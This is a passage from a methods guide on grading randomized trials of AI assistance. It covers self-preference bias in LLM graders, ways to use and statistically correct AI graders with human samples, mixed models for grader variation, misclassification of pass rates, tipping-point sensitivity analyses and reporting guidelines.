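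In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether programs would pass specific tests, then compared the verdicts with the real test results. Eight of the 12 were significantly more likely to pass a failing program if they had written it. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failing program of its own as one from an unrelated model, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares rare mistakes. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100. A majority vote of five model families reduced self-preference on an instruction-following test but didn't eliminate it.

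Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that much of this apparent self-preference was just poor judging. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On one set of general requests, a Llama model preferred its own inferior answers 39% of the time and other models' inferior answers about 32% of the time, so only the difference of about seven points could be self-preference.

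Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The models they used were older than those in Ansari's study. Confusion is also a poor explanation for Ansari's result, because random mistakes would move a model's own answer down as often as up.

Shared errors are a better explanation. If a model has learned a wrong fact, it may put that fact in an answer and later mark the answer correct. In a trial, a participant could copy the error from a chatbot, and a grader built on the same model would miss it. The AI arm would then gain marks that a human expert wouldn't have given, whether or not this counts as self-preference.

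Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed both style and facts from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then score one another's choices. They excluded two judges that, on every criterion, gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. After adjusting for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judges, they found no overall self-preference. This fits the idea that the self-preference usually found in AI graders comes from the text itself.

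Telling an AI judge that a selection was its own, rather than another model's, raised the score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. Haverals and Martin also found that author labels swayed AI judges more than they swayed people. AI graders therefore need blinding too. They process everything in the prompt, including a file name such as "AI_arm_17".

The simplest precaution against self-preference is to use a grader from a different company than the assistant. This is impossible if participants can use whichever chatbots they like, and it may not be enough even when it is possible. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured both their own outputs and those of models that behaved like them. A different company's model may also share the general preference for AI writing.

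### Four ways to use an AI grader

| Role | What the AI decides | What happens if it favours AI-assisted work |
|---|---|---|
| Sole grader | Every score | The whole preference enters the result |
| Second reader | Half of each average mark | Half of the preference enters the result |
| Screener | Which plans people read | The control arm loses more good plans |
| Corrected measure | A first score for every plan | A human-graded sample from both arms removes the preference on average |

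Using AI as the sole grader makes sense when grading is close to checking answers against a key and researchers have already tested the AI grader on similar work from both arms. It is harder to justify for open-ended work. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between two experts, but a small difference in agreement can still hide a bias that matters.

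An AI second reader is safer if its mark never enters the average. Researchers can use it to find large grading errors by having another person mark any plan on which the AI and the first human grader differ by more than, say, three points. If the AI favours one arm, these extra readings will be split unevenly between the arms, so the new grader should see neither earlier mark.

In principle, a *screener* saves the most human time, but it can discard good work without anyone checking it. AlGhamdi describes a study of 252 thermodynamics exams in which about 95% of the students GPT-4 passed deserved to pass, but it identified only about half of the students who deserved to. Sending every doubtful case to a person avoids this problem but saves less time. In a later study of GPT-5 grading calculus exams, cautious limits improved the agreement between AI and human marks but left about 70% of the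 items for people to grade.

### Correcting AI scores with a human sample

The fourth approach is to measure the bias in the AI's scores and correct for it. The AI grades everything and people grade a random sample. The researchers then find the average gap between the two on that sample and subtract it from the AI's scores. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a 2023 article in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues for the method.

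*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for pass rates, and it works in the same way for average marks:

$$\text{corrected average} = \bar{A} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(A_j - H_j)$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the AI's average mark on the plans that only it graded, *m* is the number of plans that people also graded, and $A_j$ and $H_j$ are the AI's mark and the human mark for plan *j*. If the AI is 0.8 points too generous on average, $\bar{A}$ and the average gap between the AI and human marks are both 0.8 too high, and the two errors cancel. The correction works even with a poor AI grader, provided that the human-graded plans are a random sample of the plans the formula is meant to correct.

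In a trial, researchers need to apply the formula to each arm separately. Suppose a larger version of the invented trial has 400 people in each arm, and the AI grader scores control plans 0.3 points too high on average and AI-assisted plans 0.8 points too high. If the true averages are 5.0 and 5.6, the AI's averages are 5.3 and 6.4, so the estimated gain is 1.1 points instead of 0.6.

| Human-graded sample | Subtracted from AI arm | Subtracted from control arm | Average estimated gain |
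|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Control plans only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| AI-assisted plans only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Equal numbers from both arms, one pooled correction | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Both arms, corrected separately | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Any correction that is the same for both arms cancels out when researchers subtract one arm's result from the other's. Researchers who validated an AI grader only on work from before chatbots, or only on AI output, are in the situation shown in the second and third rows.

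The correction removes the bias, but precision still depends mostly on the human sample. Suppose that people grade 40 plans in each arm, each plan going to a different grader, and that the AI's remaining error has a variance of 1.00, half of the human graders' 2.00. The gap between an AI mark and a human mark then has a variance of 3.00, and the standard error of the corrected gain is

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{3.25}{360} + \frac{3.00}{40}\right)} \approx 0.41 \text{ points}$$

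where 3.25 is the variance of the AI's marks within an arm. The 80 human marks alone would give 0.46. The AI's marks on the other 720 plans therefore improve precision about as much as 21 more human marks would. That is still a bargain if the AI marks cost almost nothing, but it is far from the 0.15 that human grading of all 800 plans would achieve.

With more human grading, the basic formula can make the estimate less precise than human marks alone would. If people graded 160 plans in each arm, the standard error would be 0.25 with the AI's marks and 0.23 without them. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the AI's marks less weight when they add more noise than information. With 40 human-graded plans per arm, the best weight would lower the standard error from 0.41 to about 0.38.

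Researchers should commit to the correction before the trial, rather than apply it only if a test finds that the AI is biased. With 40 human-graded plans per arm, the estimate of the AI's bias toward one arm has a margin of error of about 0.76 points. The test would therefore usually miss a bias of 0.5 points toward the treatment arm, which would nearly double the estimated gain if left uncorrected. Researchers should also choose the model and prompt using other plans, because a grader tuned on the human-graded sample will look more accurate on that sample than it is on the rest.

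The human graders also need blinding, because the correction moves the AI's scores towards theirs and would carry any penalty they apply for suspected AI use into the result.

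## Carrying grading error into the estimated effect

After grading, researchers have a table with one row per mark, listing the plan, its arm, the grader and the score. The simplest analysis averages each plan's marks and compares the arms as if each average were a single measurement. A *mixed model* uses every mark separately, so researchers can estimate the gain from AI and the main sources of grading error together.

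### A model that keeps every mark

For the mark that grader *g* gives to participant *i*'s plan, the model is

$$Y_{ig} = \mu + \beta A_i + u_i + s_g + d_g A_i + e_{ig}$$

$A_i$ is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm, μ is the control arm's average, and β is the average gain from AI. The other terms are:

- $u_i$, how far participant *i*'s plan is from the average for its arm
- $s_g$, the grader's severity
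- $d_g$, the *grader-specific arm effect*, which is how much larger or smaller this grader's gap between the arms is than the average grader's
- $e_{ig}$, the remaining error

The model is called "mixed" because it treats β as one fixed number, and participants and graders as samples from larger groups. In the statistics program R, researchers can write it as `score ~ arm + (1 | participant) + (arm | grader)`.

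*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) uses a similar model for ratings of published papers, in which each judge can weight a paper's characteristics differently. The model treats a judge's severity as unrelated to those weights. That may not hold in an AI trial, where a grader could be harsh overall mainly because they dislike AI-assisted plans. The formula above allows for this possibility.

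Like the Rasch model, this one can't detect a preference that all the graders share, because that preference becomes part of β.

### What averaging first loses

If every grader marks every plan, averaging the graders' marks first doesn't change the estimated gain, but it limits what researchers can conclude. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a statistics tutorial, warns that averaging over a set of items can produce conclusions that hold only for those items, and the same applies to graders. With two graders marking all 80 plans in the invented trial, averaging first gives the smaller standard error from earlier (0.40) rather than the one for graders in general (0.49). If AI had no effect, about 11% of such trials would show a significant effect, instead of the intended 5%.

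Adding a term for severity alone doesn't fix this. In simulations with data on mice, *Accessible analysis of longitudinal data with linear mixed effects models* found that models without a term for each animal's own trend produced far too many false positives. Including the term when it wasn't needed reduced power only slightly, so researchers have good reason to include the grader-specific arm effect by default.

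Averaging raters' scores also inflates standardized effects, which express a gain in standard deviations, because averaged scores vary less than single scores. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) randomized 148 three-person teams to design products with an AI assistant at different stages of the work or with no AI. Four blinded raters scored every proposal. Teams with AI during the brainstorming stage scored 0.49 points higher than teams without it. That gain is 0.83 standard deviations of the averaged scores, but calculating the effect separately for each rater gives an average of 0.59.

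The same trial illustrates how graders can disagree about the effect itself:

| Rater | Average score given | Early AI compared with no AI (standard deviations) | Early AI compared with late AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, industry expert | 3.05 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| B, doctoral researcher | 4.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| C, doctoral researcher | 5.10 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| D, industry expert | 5.36 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

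The raters differed in severity by more than two points, but this did not bias the estimated effect because each rater scored every team. Differences in how they responded to early AI are more of a concern. If all four had responded to it equally, chance alone would have given their estimates a standard deviation of about 0.2. The actual standard deviation was 0.33, so rater B probably valued the AI-assisted work less than the others did.

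Huang and colleagues also fitted a mixed model, which estimated the advantage of early over late AI at 0.39 points (95% interval 0.11 to 0.67). The model included terms for teams, proposals and raters' severity, but it assumed that the effect of the arm was the same for every rater. This assumption probably matters little here, because the raters' estimates vary about as much as chance would predict. It would matter more when comparing early AI with no AI, where treating the four raters as a sample gives an average of 0.59 standard deviations with an interval from about 0.06 to 1.11, even before allowing for chance differences between teams.

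### Why a few graders limit the conclusion

That interval is wide because four raters provide little information about how much raters in general differ. Suppose the graders in the invented trial share 160 plans, each marking equal numbers from both arms. A simple analysis calculates each grader's gap between the arms and uses the spread of those gaps to find the margin of error:

| Graders | Standard error | Margin of error if researchers already know the standard error | Typical margin if they estimate it from the graders' gaps |
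|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | ±0.83 | ±5.4 |
| 4 | 0.37 | ±0.73 | ±1.2 |
| 8 | 0.35 | ±0.68 | ±0.8 |
| 16 | 0.33 | ±0.65 | ±0.7 |

With two graders, the correct margin of error covers half the marking scale. A mixed model usually does better because it also uses the variation between individual plans, but it still has to estimate the variation between graders from only two of them. *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study based on ecological data, found that the number of groups had the strongest influence on false positives, and that this influence became negligible with five or more groups. Five graders is therefore a reasonable minimum, though the simulations didn't involve grading.

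A team with only two or three graders can treat them as fixed and limit its claim to those graders, for example "as judged by these three project managers, AI improved the plans". Readers then have to decide whether other project managers would agree. It is easy to run this analysis and still claim that the result holds for project managers in general. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes the same mistake in brain imaging, where researchers generalized from the particular pictures or words they had used. Correcting it often cut standardized effects by half or more.

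### When graders pass bad plans and fail good ones

With pass-or-fail outcomes, equal error rates in both arms shrink the gap between the pass rates, and they can shrink the ratio too. Take a new invented example, apart from the trial used so far. Without AI, 10% of plans are good, and with AI, 20% are. Graders pass 80% of the good plans and 5% of the bad ones, whichever arm they come from. The observed pass rates are

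$$\text{control: } 0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 12.5\%$$

$$\text{AI: } 0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 20\%$$

AI doubled the success rate, but the observed ratio is only 1.6.

Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, derive a formula for this shrinkage in studies of medical databases:

$$\text{observed ratio} = R + \frac{1 - R}{p\,(L - 1) + 1}$$

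*R* is the true ratio, *p* is the true success rate in the control arm, and *L* is the share of good plans that pass divided by the share of bad plans that pass. Here *L* is 0.80/0.05, or 16, which gives 2 − 1/2.5 = 1.6.

Most of the error in the ratio comes from passing 5% of the bad plans. If graders never passed a bad plan but still failed a fifth of the good ones, the observed rates would be 8% and 16%, and the ratio would be correct. If they passed every good plan and 5% of the bad ones, the ratio would be about 1.66. When success is rare, most plans are bad, so even a low false-pass rate produces many false successes. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* found the same pattern in simulations. Missing some infections equally in both groups hardly changed the estimate as long as there were no false positives, but a false-positive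 rate of 1% always made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

Now suppose that AI does nothing, so 10% of plans are good in both arms, but AI-assisted plans read well and graders pass 10% of the bad ones instead of 5%. The control rate is still 12.5%. The AI rate is

$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 17\%$$

The ratio is 1.36 even when there is no real effect. A trial with about 970 people in each arm would have an 80% chance of finding this difference statistically significant.

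The two errors can also offset each other, which hides both. If AI doubles the true success rate and its polish also doubles the false-pass rate, the observed success rates are 12.5% without AI and 24% with it. Their ratio is 1.92, close to the true ratio of 2.

### Correcting the pass rates

If researchers know the error rates, they can reverse the calculation:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-pass rate}}{\text{share of good plans passed} - \text{false-pass rate}}$$

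In the example where AI has no effect, correcting with each arm's own false-pass rate changes 12.5% and 17% to 10% in both arms. But if researchers apply the control arm's 5% to both arms, they get 10% and 16%, which raises the false ratio from 1.36 to 1.6.

Researchers can estimate grading error rates from practice plans whose correct verdict they know, provided that these include work done with and without AI. They need many such plans. If graders wrongly pass two of 40 bad practice plans, the true false-pass rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, so a set this small can't distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%.

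When the rates are this uncertain, researchers can try a range of them. *Detection of crown-like structures in breast adipose tissue and clinical outcomes* examined a feature that blinded pathologists had probably missed in some patients, because they looked at only one slice of tissue from each. Assuming that the pathologists found the feature in 60% of patients who had it and wrongly reported it in 1% of those who didn't, the researchers corrected one odds ratio from 1.16 to 1.23. For survival, they drew error rates at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times and reran the analysis each time. This method suits graded trials, as long as researchers let the error rates differ between the arms. The cancer study assumed the same rates in every group, which is the assumption most in doubt when graders can recognize AI use from style.

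### Reporting how much the result depends on the grading

A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the main analysis under different assumptions or with different data. The easiest one to report is the effect for each grader, as in the table of four raters above. Huang and colleagues also dropped each rater in turn, and the advantage of early over late AI stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 points. It was 0.28 points with only the two doctoral researchers' scores and 0.44 with only the two industry experts' scores. The benefit of early AI over no AI, however, lost statistical significance when the team used only the doctoral researchers' scores.

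Researchers can report how many verdicts a committee changed in each arm, alongside the results with and without its decisions. Even equal numbers of changes can alter the ratio of pass rates. In the pass-or-fail example with 200 people per arm, graders would pass about 25 control plans and 40 AI-assisted ones. If a committee overturned five passes in each arm, the ratio would rise from 1.6 to 1.75.

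Splitting the result by the grader's guess of the arm is riskier. Discarding correct guesses made AI look harmful in the earlier example, and a split can just as easily create a false benefit. Suppose AI does nothing, 10% of plans are good in each arm, and graders judge every plan correctly. They then attribute 60% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones in each arm to AI. Among the plans whose arm they guessed correctly, 18% pass in the AI arm and 6% in the control arm, so AI seems to triple success. The figures are reversed among the wrong guesses. A reader could easily conclude that unblinded graders had favoured AI, although the graders' guesses had no effect on their verdicts.

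Comparing plans about which graders made the same guess avoids this mistake but can introduce another. If writing style reveals which plans were AI-assisted, graders will suspect AI-assisted plans of any quality, while a control plan may have to be unusually good before they suspect it. Among the suspected plans, the control arm would then look better only because of how those plans were selected. Researchers should therefore report results split by guess only as a description.

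A more useful figure is the *tipping point*, the amount of bias that would remove the result. In the pass-or-fail example, the observed rates are 12.5% and 20%. If AI actually had no effect, graders must have passed about 13% of the bad plans in the AI arm, compared with 5% in the control arm. That is seven or eight extra mistakes per 100 plans, which is plausible.

Researchers can test the sceptic's explanation by rechecking some of the AI arm's passes, preferably by a method that style can't affect, such as trying the plan out. About four in every 20 of those passes would be mistakes if AI doubled success, compared with about 12 if it had no effect. Rechecking 20 plans could therefore come close to settling the question, while adding another thousand participants would not.

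The invented trial with 1,280 participants estimated a gain of 0.60 marks out of ten (0.37 to 0.83). If grading bias had inflated the gain by 0.37 points, correcting for it would lower the bottom of the interval to zero. A bias of 0.60 points would account for the whole estimate. If graders suspected AI use as accurately as the physicists who read research proposals, they would have to add 0.73 points to every suspected plan to produce a bias of 0.37, and 1.18 points to produce a bias of 0.60.

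Huang and colleagues calculated a tipping point for a different worry, that raters undervalued teams that submitted many ideas. Teams with late AI submitted 0.78 more proposals on average than teams with early AI. Early AI's advantage of 0.36 points would vanish if teams received an extra 0.46 points for each proposal they submitted. The raters gave about 0.18 points less for each additional proposal. If that whole reduction were unfair, correcting it would still leave early AI about 0.22 points ahead, though with borderline statistical significance.

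### What the guidelines ask for

In August 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* noted that AI evaluation had no reporting standards for human uplift studies and suggested borrowing standards from other fields, including CONSORT for results and its companion SPIRIT for trial protocols. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, attempts to fill that gap. Two of its 33 items deal directly with grading.

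Under item 16, researchers should report whether participants, trial staff, graders and analysts were blinded, and say where blinding was impossible. For work that people grade, they should remove metadata, shuffle the order and use blinded graders who have no other part in the study. They should also hold calibration sessions, watch for drift and measure agreement, with a minimum such as an ICC above 0.70. Under item 18, researchers should use identical rubrics and scoring criteria in both arms, register them before data collection, and avoid searching for new measures of quality after the first ones show no effect.

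These are sensible requirements, but item 16 doesn't say whether the reliability threshold applies to one grader or to the average of several. A trial can also miss the threshold and still produce strong evidence. In the product-design trial, the ICC for the average of four raters was only 0.44, yet the benefit of early AI over no AI had a P value of 0.002. That meets even the guidelines' strict standard of 0.005 for new claims about AI. (The advantage of early over late AI, at 0.018, does not.)

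*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes CONSORT 2025 as a minimum list of what to report, not a set of correct methods.

| | May 2026 guidelines | CONSORT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Planning, running and reporting AI trials | Reporting randomized trials of any kind |
| Blinding | Report every role's status; also specifies how to blind graders | Report who was blinded and how |
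| Agreement between graders | Measure it and set a minimum | No separate checklist item |
| Scoring criteria | Identical in both arms and registered first | Report the outcomes specified in advance and explain important changes |
| Extra analyses | Report all of them, separating planned from unplanned | Separate planned from unplanned |
| Guesses of the arm | Not part of item 16 | No checklist item, but report them fully if collected |

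Hopewell and colleagues leave guesses off the checklist for much the same reason that Sackett opposed collecting them. They want researchers to report the risk of unblinding, which only 8% of 300 publications on blinded trials had done. In an AI trial, researchers would report what the style of the work might have revealed. Item 16 covers metadata but not style, and neither document covers each grader's average in each arm, so researchers should add style and these averages to their reports.

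CONSORT has also been tested more than the AI guidelines. It dates from 1996, more than 300 people took part in the survey for its latest revision, and journals that endorse it tend to publish better trial reports. The AI guidelines draw on established methods, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Researchers don't always follow even a well-established checklist. O'Keeffe found that 39% of the studies in the review of psychological trials gave too little detail about how they managed blinding.

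### What to fix before the trial

A seemingly minor scoring decision changed the result of the product-design trial. Each team could submit several proposals, and the main outcome was their average score. By that measure, late AI did no better than no AI (the difference of 0.12 points could easily be chance). But late AI was clearly better when Huang and colleagues used each team's best proposal (a difference of 0.43 points) or its total score (6.3 points). Researchers who chose among these measures after seeing the data could report either that late AI works or that it doesn't.

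The choice of grader mattered as well. The four raters preferred work done with early AI to work done with late AI by 0.59 standard deviations, while a panel of ten AI models saw no difference. Researchers should therefore register at least the following decisions before they see any scores:

| Decision | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Endpoint | The rubric, any pass mark, and how items or several deliverables combine into one score |
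| Graders | Who qualifies, how many will grade, and how plans reach them |
| Editing | What the editor removes or changes, applied to both arms |
| Disagreement | The gap that triggers another reading, and whether the main result uses marks from before or after discussion |
| Problems | What happens if a grader drifts, leaves or learns an arm |
| AI graders | The model version, the prompt, and the human sample used to correct the scores |
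| Analysis | The terms in the model, and a simpler version in case the full one can't be fitted |
| Sensitivity | Which analyses to run, and how large a bias the researchers consider plausible |

A trial's plan for handling problems can be short. The published analysis plan *Self-management education for adults with poorly controlled epilepsy (SMILE (UK))* covers the replacement of an unblinded assessor in one sentence.

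Researchers are more likely to leave out the plausible size of bias than any other entry, and it is hard to choose fairly once they know the tipping point. A team that has just found a gain of 0.6 points will be inclined to think a bias of 0.6 points, enough to erase the gain, is impossible.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers share their rubrics, AI prompts, analysis code and anonymized data after the trial. For a graded trial, the data should include every original mark and a code for the grader who gave it, because nobody can recover the differences between graders from averages.
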